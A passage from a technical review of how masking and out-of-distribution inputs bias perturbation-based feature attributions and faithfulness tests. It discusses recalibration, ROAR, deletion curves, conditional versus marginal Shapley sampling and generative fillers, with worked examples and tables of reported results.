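Standard scaling made the ViT's calibration on masked images worse, so good calibration on real images does not guarantee it on masked ones. ReCalX also reduced the largest error for neural networks on tabular data by 7% to 92%.

ReCalX made the explanation scores from LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-feature masking more stable under tiny changes to an image, for nearly every model and filler tested. On an electricity dataset, retraining without the three features ranked highest with ReCalX raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking.

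A shorter paper on the method, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025), compared Shapley scores with the image regions that people consider important. The rank correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 for a DenseNet and from 0.13 to 0.17 for a ViT. This is weaker evidence, because an explanation should show what the model uses, even if people would use something else. For example, if a network recognises boats by the water around them, the water should get a high score.

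### What recalibration cannot recover

Neither method recovers what the model would have output on a realistic input. ReCalX can't change the predicted class, because dividing all the logits by the same temperature preserves their order. If masking makes a model assign 90% probability to "healthy" for a scan with a tumour, a high temperature can lower that towards 50% but not below it. MCal can change the predicted class, but it applies the same formula to every input with the same masking rate.

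Even a perfect calibrator has this problem. In the census example, suppose that 45% of married husbands and 5% of never-married people outside a family earn more than $50,000, as the model predicts. Marginal sampling can create the impossible record "married, not in family" in two ways:

| Person explained | Feature kept | Output on the impossible record | Output on a realistic record with the same kept feature |
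|---|---|---|---|
| married, husband | married | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| never married, not in family | not in family | 0.35 | 0.05 |

A calibrator receives only the output, 0.35. Both cases are equally common, so it changes the output to 0.25, the average of 0.45 and 0.05, which is wrong for both people. The other impossible record, "never married, husband", also gets 0.25.

The correction still helps here because both impossible outputs become 0.25, so swapping them no longer changes the explanation. For the never-married person, each feature now gets a score of −0.10, the same as under conditional sampling.

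Recalibration makes attributions worse for the earlier census model that ignores relationship. Marginal sampling correctly attributes the whole −0.20 to marital status. After perfect calibration for each coalition size, marital status gets −0.15 and relationship gets −0.05, so a quarter of the credit goes to a feature the model never uses. This happens because a calibrator fitted to true outcomes adds information about the world that the model doesn't have. Recalibrated scores therefore describe the model and its calibrator together, which makes them a poor basis for auditing the model alone.

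### Removing words

With text, an analyst can delete a word, replace it with a special mask token or make the model ignore its position. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, pointed out that the model's output may then depend on factors unrelated to the training data. Their example is a BERT language model fine-tuned to classify single words as positive or negative. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token, which never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Every attribution score is measured against the output for this token, which depends largely on the model's initial weights and the random seed.

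They compared five ways of removing words, using BERT and RoBERTa models trained with ten random seeds on two datasets. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the drop in accuracy. Using mask tokens or ignoring the removed positions generally lowered accuracy the least. Replacing a token's internal representation with zeros lowered it by up to 10 points more than using a mask token. Averaging over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

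Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that inputs are further out of distribution, but this is doubtful when words are replaced with other words. If "terrible" becomes "wonderful" in a film review, the sentence is still realistic and the model should change its answer.

Their remedy was to train the model on masked text. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of the tokens. This improved accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

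*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tested a similar approach on fully masked text, where a model can do no better than guess the most common class. Models trained only on normal text did worse than this baseline, while models trained partly on masked text matched it. The second group needed about twice as many passes through the data, and training was unstable on two tasks.

Retraining on masked inputs is more thorough than recalibration because the model learns from the remaining words, not just from its own distorted outputs. But it produces a different model, so if the original is already in use, explanations of the retrained model may not apply to it.

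### Large language models

Masking is a bigger problem for models that predict the next word, because their training doesn't involve filling in gaps. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured the share of masked text that is out-of-distribution (OOD) for such models. They removed words that an attribution method had ranked as important from film-review sentences, and counted a altered sentence as OOD if its likelihood was lower than that of 99% of the original sentences. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

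| How words were removed | OOD share, fine-tuned on the reviews | OOD share, general instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replaced with an "unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–99.8% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–98.5% |
| Position ignored | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |

The low shares for the fine-tuned version are hard to interpret. The threshold flags 1% of real sentences by design, so a share of zero means masked sentences looked more normal than real ones. Fine-tuning may have made the model tolerant of gaps or made its likelihoods useless for detecting them.

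The high shares cast doubt on the common assumption that replacing words with a mask token adds no out-of-distribution artefacts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives this as its reason for using a mask token. The assumption may hold for some models, but it needs checking for each one.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) suspect in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* that out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs mislead SHAP. They asked a chat version of Gemma-2 which of two statements was illogical, then changed a few words so that the correct answer changed. SHAP gave those words a higher average score than the rest in only 12% of the altered cases. Activation patching, which copies internal states between runs of the model, did so in nearly 95%. The comparison favors activation patching, because copying the original states back at the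 changed words largely undoes the change. SHAP's 12% is still poor, but the experiment doesn't show that OOD inputs caused it.

The newest evidence of missingness bias comes from much larger models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight large language models on language-understanding tasks after removing all the nouns. In the main task, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single answer to 87% of the items, up from 52% with the nouns included. Muse Glimmer 30B gave a single answer to at least 96% of the items on each of three datasets.

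They corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all the noun-free items, which is similar to using MCal with only the constant $b$. This reduced GPT-4o's accuracy loss on MNLI from 28 points to 21. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share of above-chance performance that remained without nouns rose from 22% to 49%. A shift in the outputs therefore explains part of the loss, but much of the rest may be unavoidable, since sentences without nouns often don't contain enough information to answer the question.

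A model can score well on such text without understanding what remains. The models that answered without reasoning first kept 36–70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a similar task whose questions were written to fool language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the gap to shortcuts, such as negation words that hint at a contradiction. They found the same pattern on 368 new items that none of the models could have seen in training. Adding five noun-free examples to the prompt did not help, so a few examples in a prompt do not seem to give the same benefit as training on masked text.

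## Are tests of attribution methods affected too?

Many tests of attribution methods also run the model on masked inputs, so they can have the same problem as the methods. Researchers call scores faithful if they reflect what the model uses. Nobody knows the correct scores for a complicated network, so researchers usually check faithfulness by removing the features with the highest scores and recording how the output changes.

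### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined two such tests for images. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution score.
2. Replace them with a constant colour, a few at a time, highest scores first.
3. After each step, record the network's probability for the class it originally predicted.
4. Plot these probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

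In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means that the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't rely on human judgement, because people can penalise a correct explanation for including background that the network uses.

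But the filler can lower the probability by itself. Suppose a photograph of a dog has four patches: head, body, grass and sky. The network uses only the head and body, but it classifies a grey square against the sky as a road sign. The table gives invented probabilities for "dog" as patches are removed in ranked order. The correct ranking is head, body, grass, sky, and the reversed ranking starts with the sky. The ideal filler removes a patch's information and has no other effect.

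| Patches removed | Correct ranking, ideal filler | Reversed ranking, ideal filler | Correct ranking, grey filler | Reversed ranking, grey filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Area under the curve | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

With grey squares, the reversed ranking wins. Its first step leaves the whole dog visible, yet the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.10.

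Real networks behave similarly because of missingness bias. When Ademi and colleagues blacked out parts of portraits, their hair-colour network shifted strongly towards predicting black hair. A deletion test that uses black squares could therefore give a good score to almost any ranking on a portrait of a blond person.

Petsiuk and colleagues warned of this risk, noting that an oval region restored to a plain canvas might be classified as a balloon. They chose a blurred canvas for insertion to reduce the risk. For deletion they kept the constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred regions from their surroundings. They described the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, but a filler that fools the classifier without removing any evidence also meets that aim.

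*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that the deletion test favours maps that pick out a few sharp regions, while the insertion test favours more spread-out ones. The paper prefers deletion because it starts near the original image, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. That is a fair point, but the paper's own attribution method also does best on deletion.

### Retraining on altered images

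In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so the original network's drop in accuracy was a poor measure of how much information had been removed.

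Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains new networks:

1. Use the original network to compute attribution scores for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour, at levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images at each level.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts as a better ranking.

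They applied it to methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along the path from a black image to the real one) did no better on three image datasets than a random ranking or an edge detector that ignores the network. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, did not beat the random ranking either. Two variants of SmoothGrad clearly did, one that squares the gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance.

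The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different network from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. In the earlier census model that ignores relationship, a correct explanation gives marital status all the credit. If an analyst removes marital status and retrains, the new model can predict equally well from relationship. ROAR would then score the correct ranking no better than the reverse ranking.

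Their own artificial example has this weakness. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the outcome. Removing the other 12 first, without retraining, quickly lowered accuracy, which they treat as a failure of the deletion test. But all 16 features share a random disturbance roughly ten times as large as the signal, and their least-squares model can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel it. Those features matter to the original model, even though a retrained one can do without them.

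### Why ROAR can underrate a method

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another flaw in ROAR. It removes features from the highest score down, so features with large negative scores are removed last. Those features can still contain plenty of information about the class, and the new network learns to use it.

A feature can even get a negative score for a class that it supports. Suppose a network's logits are 2 for "kite" and 0 for "hawk", which gives "kite" a probability of 0.88. A feature that adds 1 to the "kite" logit and 3 to the "hawk" logit makes both 3, so the probability of "kite" falls to 0.50. The feature gets a negative score for "kite", so ROAR leaves it in the image, where it may help a new network recognise the kite.

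Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring features instead and removing the rest, so that high accuracy after retraining counts in an attribution method's favor. One version retrains only the network's last layer, to save time and stay closer to the original network. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the usual passes through it, this version takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining.

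On three small image datasets, with 90% of the features removed, ROAR again ranked all three gradient methods below random. The versions that keep the highest-scoring features ranked integrated gradients first every time. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of their tests because theory predicts that integrated gradients should do best. But if we accept a test because it ranks the expected method first, that ranking isn't much evidence for the method. The filler is also the same blank baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may give the method an advantage. More reassuringly, the test results can contradict the theory, as when integrated gradients did barely better than random on Swin, a transformer trained on ImageNet.

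Retraining also leaves other biases in place. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR persistently favours blurry attribution maps.

### Training on altered images from the start

One can train a single network to handle masked images instead of retraining for every attribution method. Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, did this by altering about half of the training batches. For each altered batch, they drew a masking rate between zero and a maximum, such as 30%, set that share of pixels, chosen at random, to zero, and occasionally enlarged a masked pixel into a square. The procedure doesn't use attribution scores, so the same network can be used to test every method.

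They measured the area between two curves, one from removing the least important pixels first and one from removing the most important first. A larger area is better, and a random ranking gets zero. These are some of the results for a network trained on photographs of food, with signed scores for the first three methods:

| Attribution method | Normal training | Training with masked images |
|---|---|---|
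| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Integrated gradients went from second-worst to second-best among the nine variants tested. Removing pixels in order, starting with the most negative scores, initially raised the output with the new training, as it should if those pixels are evidence against the class, but lowered it immediately with normal training.

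Retraining lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2 percentage points on the three datasets. As with any retraining, the results apply to a different network, which may simply be easier to explain than the original.

Another gap is that the training masks are random, while a deletion test removes pixels chosen by an attribution method. For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* masked the words that each attribution method ranked highest, then tested whether the network's response to the masked text was out-of-distribution. Only models trained partly on masked text consistently passed, meaning that the test found no difference, though it could have missed one.

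### Scoring the filler and combining two orders

A different approach leaves the network alone and measures how well it copes with each filler. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, start with the area under a deletion curve for any removal order $\pi$ of $n$ patches:

$$\mathrm{AUC}[\pi] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f_{\hat c}\bigl(x^{(\pi,s)}\bigr).$$

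Here $x^{(\pi,s)}$ is the image after the first $s$ patches in that order have gone, and $f_{\hat c}$ is the probability of the originally predicted class. Their R-OMS score (for "reference out-of-model-scope") is the average area over random orders:

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\mathrm{AUC}[\pi]\bigr].$$

Despite the name, a high R-OMS score is good, because it means the network still recognises the original class after random removal. R-OMS measures this tolerance, not whether an image lies outside the reference region. One ResNet-50, but not another, stayed confident even when large parts of an image were a flat colour, probably because it had learned in training to ignore such patches.

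They tested 40 combinations of five fillers, four patch counts and two networks on 100 ImageNet photographs. Filling the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates plausible image content, gave the highest R-OMS scores. Patches from random training images gave low scores, although each patch was part of a real photograph. When the score was low, a random ranking consistently beat established attribution methods.

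The rankings of the attribution methods also depended on the setup. Removing the most important patches first (MIF) produced 17 different rankings across the 40 setups, and removing the least important first (LIF) produced 23. Blücher and colleagues combined the two areas for a set of scores $\phi$ into the symmetric relevance gain:

$$\mathrm{SRG}[\phi] = \mathrm{LIF}[\phi] - \mathrm{MIF}[\phi] = \bigl(\mathrm{LIF}[\phi] - \text{R-OMS}\bigr) + \bigl(\text{R-OMS} - \mathrm{MIF}[\phi]\bigr).$$

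R-OMS cancels out, so a filler that lowers both curves equally doesn't change the result. This reduced the number of rankings to seven, which differed mostly on the weaker methods.

The measure is clearly more consistent, but it can still be wrong. In the dog example, the correct ranking has an SRG of 0.72 − 0.24 = 0.48 with the ideal filler and 0.17 − 0.24 = −0.07 with grey squares. The subtraction fails because the grey filler does most damage in one patch, the sky, and so affects the two orders differently.

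### Painting in a different object

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the 10% to 50% of patches ranked most important as the network's second-choice class for the image. The ranking is credited only if the network switches to that class, so a fall in probability because the altered image looks like a jigsaw puzzle doesn't count.

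They compared how far each test separated real attribution methods from a random ranking, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1:

| Filler in the test | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

For a vision transformer, repainting did about as well as blur and average colour. On the other three networks, the usual tests ranked SmoothGrad first, while repainting favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad. Cohen and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad's scattered maps benefited from artefacts. This is plausible, but the image generator also repaints scattered pixels poorly. They reduced that problem by working with whole patches, though the test may still favour compact maps.

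The test has other weaknesses. It gives a higher score if the attribution method's new map highlights the repainted area, so it relies partly on the method it is evaluating. The generator can also add a new object in the background without replacing the original evidence, which is why the repainting stops at 50%. The test covers only images whose second-choice class the generator can draw reliably, which for ResNet-50 means 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Participants in a 22-person study strongly preferred the maps that the test ranked first, but maps that look convincing may not match what the network uses.

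### Flood images

Sometimes a filler has a physical meaning. In radar images, smooth water usually appears dark, so a dark patch is evidence of water. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) tested five fillers on a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. When Schlegel and Hänsch first tried a deletion test with random noise, the network labelled the altered regions as water regardless of what had been there before.

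They switched to replacing water with the average background value and background with the average water value. This avoids the first artefact but adds evidence for the opposite class, so the result depends on both what the replacement removes and how convincing it is.

No filler was best in every type of scene. Explanations made with the darkest value in each image did badly because they ranked land above water, and the network's water map often stayed accurate until most of the highest-ranked regions had been removed. Explanations made by shuffling the pixels within each patch looked much better in scenes with narrow rivers or scattered pools, where the map deteriorated almost as soon as removal began. But shuffling had mixed water and land pixels within the patches, so the high scores probably reflected broken shorelines rather than the water itself. Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that an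 explanation can pass the test for the wrong reason.

### When the test and the method share a filler

The choice of filler can determine which method scores best, even without odd artefacts. Ademi and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on their portraits with black, grey, blurred, mean-coloured and generated fillers. Each version of LIME did best when the test used the same filler as the explanation. LIME with grey patches estimates how the output changes when segments turn grey, and a grey deletion test measures almost exactly that. Ademi and colleagues were therefore reluctant to draw firm conclusions from the scores. They argue for generated fillers because these preserve relationships between features, but a test with generated fillers would still favour explanations that use the same fillers.

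Blücher and colleagues give an idea of how large this advantage is. In a test that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same filler had an SRG of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for Shapley values computed with the average colour. The best method not based on Shapley values scored 0.35. Shapley values therefore ranked first with either filler, but a difference of 0.07 could easily change the ranking of methods with closer scores.

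### What a faithfulness score can show

A deletion score measures how well a ranking predicts the network's response to one filler. This is useful if the filler can occur in practice, as when a dead sensor returns zeros. The score is weaker evidence about what the network uses in an intact image.

The earlier bound on value functions also applies to deletion tests. If two networks differ only outside the reference region, and by at most $B$, the areas under their deletion curves can differ by at most $B$ times the fraction of the curve that lies outside the region. If every image with more than 10% of its pixels removed is outside the region, that limit is $0.9B$, so the same ranking could get very different scores on the two networks.

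An analyst can narrow this down by estimating the OOD share at each point on the curve, instead of one share for the whole test. A gap between a ranking and a random order is much better evidence if it appears early, while most altered images are still inside the region, than if it appears when half the image is grey. The comparison should also include a filler that none of the competing methods used. If a method wins only with its own filler, the test has mostly measured how well the method and the filler match.

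## Can attributions be computed on realistic inputs, and at what cost?

An analyst who finds a high OOD share can generate more plausible inputs, give the suspicious ones less weight, discard them or use only real records. These remedies take computing time, but the bigger drawback is often that they change what the scores measure.

### Learning to fill in absent features

Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment showed how badly marginal sampling can go wrong. They also developed two ways to estimate the value function for conditional sampling.

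The first trains a VAE on real records, along with a second encoder that receives only the kept features. The value −1, which never occurs in the data, stands in for the absent ones. Training pulls the second encoder's codes towards those that the ordinary encoder produces for the complete record. Evaluating a coalition then takes four steps:

1. Give the kept features to the second encoder, which returns a distribution over codes.
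2. Draw a code and decode it into values for the absent features.
3. Run the explained model on the completed record.
4. Repeat with new codes and average the outputs.

The second way needs no generated records. It trains a surrogate network $g$ to predict the explained model's output on a complete record from part of that record, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\bigl|f(x) - g(x_S)\bigr|^2,$$

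where the coalitions $S$ come up as often as their weights in the Shapley formula require. Since the mean is the prediction with the lowest squared error, a perfect surrogate returns exactly $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$. The explained model runs only on real records, so its behaviour outside the data no longer matters. The analyst has to trust the surrogate instead.

The table gives the mean squared error of each method's predictions from partial records. The error can't reach zero, because part of a record doesn't determine the model's output.

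| Dataset | Marginal sampling | VAE | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use (ten yes-or-no answers) | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The drug-use data have so few possible answers that Frye and colleagues could find real records to match each coalition. This gave them the lowest achievable error, 0.0436. Compared with marginal sampling, the VAE removed about half of the avoidable error and the surrogate about 97%. The surrogate also needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations and varied less between training runs. However, every new model needs its own surrogate, while one VAE can be used for all models trained on the same data. Taufiq and colleagues consider the surrogate harder to train than the model it imitates.

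Marginal sampling was bound to do badly here because the error is measured against the conditional value, which marginal sampling doesn't estimate. The table is therefore good evidence that the estimators work, but not that conditional scores are the right ones to use.

Frye and colleagues also trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the drug-use features and used the forests' accuracies as the value function. The Shapley values agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest trained on all ten features. Conditional scores thus indicate how informative each feature is about the outcome, even if the explained model could make its predictions without that feature.

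### Should a feature that the model ignores get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, answer no. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values that somebody enters into the program. Marital status and relationship depend on each other in real life, but typing a new marital status into one field doesn't change the other. To explain the program, one should therefore set some inputs and leave the rest at their usual joint distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value set by hand,

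$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p}\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is marginal sampling. Conditional sampling treats the kept values as observations, so they change what to expect in the other fields.

The simplest example from Janzing and colleagues has the same structure as the earlier census model that ignores the relationship feature, and conditional sampling again splits the credit equally between the two features. The ignored feature gets credit because it changes the value function under conditional sampling. This is consistent with the Shapley rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing, because that rule applies to the value function, not the model. They conclude that SHAP's shortcut of ignoring dependence was right but its theoretical justification was wrong.

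On this view, impossible records are a weak objection, because the model's output for a never-married husband is still a fact about the model. Others find such facts unhelpful. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, because querying the model where there are no data can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both approaches, including that conditional sampling requires another model of how the features are related.

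Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional sampling depends on the application. In a linear model, marginal sampling gives each feature a score equal to its weight times its distance from the mean, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, regardless of correlations. For their example $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with every feature one standard deviation above a mean of zero, the marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, so those two features score almost the same even though their weights are 2 and 3.

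Chen and colleagues use loans to illustrate the case for marginal sampling. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley score, and replaced as many as ten of them with their averages in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. But in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly its marginal score, so the test strongly favored the marginal ranking. That ranking would be less useful to an applicant who can't change one entry without changing others.

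To support conditional sampling, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking at every position in the list, because conditional sampling also gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. Changing the model is sometimes enough, since an elastic net spreads its weights across correlated genes and can therefore share the credit among them even with marginal sampling.

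Conditional sampling can even assign credit to a column that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then added body mass index only when computing the explanation. Body mass index received some of the credit, and the other features became relatively less important. The scores therefore depend partly on which columns the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help detect when a model relies indirectly on an excluded variable, though they acknowledge that a correlation analysis could also do so.

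A third position is to use causal knowledge about the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) lets a change in one feature affect the features it causes, and splits each score into direct and indirect parts. In the bicycle-rental data, changing the temperature would change the "feels like" temperature, but not the other way round. This seems closer to how people think about causes, but the analyst has to know the causal order of the features, and in many tables that order isn't obvious.

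Chen and colleagues sensibly propose choosing between conditional and marginal scores based on the question being asked. But neither suits someone who wants to know which inputs a model uses when it processes real people. Conditional scores also reflect correlations between features, while marginal scores for a tall person with long arms are computed mostly from people who don't exist.

### Generating whole portraits

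Ademi and colleagues adapt LIME to use realistic inputs. Their method, POMELO, generates 800 new versions of the whole portrait instead of removing segments of it, then relates the differences to the model's predictions.

Their flow sampler encodes the portrait as a list of numbers $z$, draws a random list $z^*$ from a standard Gaussian and mixes the two:

$$\tilde z = (1-\lambda)\,z + \lambda\,z^*.$$

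Each number in the list has its own random mixing factor $\lambda$, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.3. Running the flow in reverse turns $\tilde z$ into a new portrait. The diffusion sampler adds noise to the portrait over 50 steps using an almost exactly reversible rule. It then removes the noise over another 50 steps with some fresh randomness, so the result drifts from the original.

Every segment changes to some degree, so LIME's ones and zeros no longer work. POMELO replaces them with a similarity for each segment $i$,

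$$r_i = 1 - \frac{D(x_i, \tilde x_i)}{\max_v D(x_i, v)},$$

where $D$ adds up the absolute pixel differences and the denominator is the largest difference possible. The rest is ordinary LIME: a weighted linear regression predicts the model's output from the similarities, and its coefficients are the scores.

The diffusion sampler's images had an average Mahalanobis score of 415 and the flow sampler's 398, compared with 413 for real portraits and 611 for grey-patched ones. The flow's lower score may reflect a flaw in the mixing step. The average of two independent Gaussian lists is typically shorter than either list, and with these settings the squared length of $\tilde z$ is only about 68% of a typical code's. The code for a 64 by 64 pixel portrait has 12,288 numbers, so if the flow fits well, nearly all real portraits have codes with squared lengths within 4% of the average. The generated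 portraits would then lie too close to the centre, like the half-masked records with 100 features, and a typicality test would flag almost all of them. They may still look good, only smoother or more average than real photographs.

Ademi and colleagues compared the explanations for a hair-colour model with human-drawn outlines of facial regions. Explanations from the generative samplers, especially the flow, overlapped more with the outlines than LIME's did. In the main text, they also report better precision (the fraction of highlighted pixels inside the outline), but in the appendix they describe precision as about equal. They acknowledge that overlap with the outlines doesn't show that an explanation captures what the model uses.

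POMELO's attributions could look right when the model is wrong, or the reverse. If every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the sampler would change hair and eyes together, and both would get high scores even if the model used only the hair. Ademi and colleagues consider this useful for finding spurious correlations, and they acknowledge that POMELO explains the model and the data together, a trade-off it shares with conditional sampling.

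Greater realism did not make the explanations more stable either. Across five repeats of each explanation, filling segments with their mean colour gave results that varied about a tenth as much as those from the generative samplers. Blacking segments out gave the least stable results.

| Way of altering the image | Time per 1,000 images | Time for 5,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's usual fillers | 2 seconds | 2.2 hours |
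| Flow | 5 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Diffusion | 35 seconds | 39 hours |

The last column is based on 800 images per explanation and excludes the model's own running time. The measured times are for small images on a single graphics card and exclude training the generator, which requires the model's training data or similar data. An analyst can save some time by reusing the images, since they don't depend on the segments or the model being explained.

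### Multiplying outputs by an inlier score

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, keep the grey patches and change how much each output counts. They prefer this to generating image content, which is slow and doesn't guarantee realistic results. They also reject a cut-off, because it treats all inputs on the same side alike and is hard for users to set.

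Their detector is a second network, trained on the same data as the explained one. For each class, it measures the cosine similarity between the image's penultimate-layer outputs and that class's weights. If $m(P)$ is the highest of these similarities for a masked image $P$, the inlier score is

$$s(P) = \frac{m(P) - m(\text{grey})}{m(\text{original}) - m(\text{grey})},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. An all-grey image therefore scores 0 and the original scores 1. The attribution method then uses the model's probability for the class multiplied by $s$. Qiu and colleagues justify the product as an estimate of the probability that the image both belongs to the class and comes from the data distribution.

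Multiplying a masked image's output by a low inlier score turns the output into evidence that the object is missing, rather than giving it less weight. Suppose a network gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a dog, and still does after a grey square covers part of the sky. Occlusion correctly gives the sky a score of zero. If the masked image has an inlier score of 0.8, the adjusted score is 0.90 − 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.18, so the sky gets a positive score only because covering it made the picture unusual.

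The product also corrects errors in only one direction. If the grey square makes the network predict a road sign and the probability of "dog" drops to 0.10, the sky wrongly gets an attribution of 0.80 without the correction and 0.82 with it. Missingness bias often lowers the probability of the original class in this way, so the correction will often increase the error.

Taufiq and colleagues raise a similar objection to another method, which multiplies the model's output by the data density. In their example, the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard Gaussians and the model is $f = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model's output, so the product depends only on $x_2$. The method therefore gives no credit to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

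Qiu and colleagues got mixed results in their own deletion tests, where a lower area under the curve is better. They adjusted occlusion and RISE, an attribution method that covers images with random masks and sums the masks, weighted by the model's outputs.

| Method and images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adjusted | VGG16, standard | VGG16, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, ImageNet | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
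| RISE, VOC | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.136 |
| Occlusion, ImageNet | 0.179 | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Occlusion, VOC | 0.183 | 0.251 | 0.098 | 0.159 |

On VOC, a smaller collection of photographs, the adjustment made every result worse. Qiu and colleagues also report a deletion test in which the adjusted methods always do better, but here again the test and the methods share a component, because both use the inlier score.

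The largest gains came in "degradation cases", the roughly 7% of images where the prediction hardly changes whatever the mask covers. RISE produces nearly the same map for all of these images. With the adjustment, the highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 95% of such ImageNet cases for ResNet-50, up from 79%. But if the model's output is constant, the adjusted map is the sum of the masks weighted by their inlier scores, so it shows where the detector finds the object and contains almost no information about the model.

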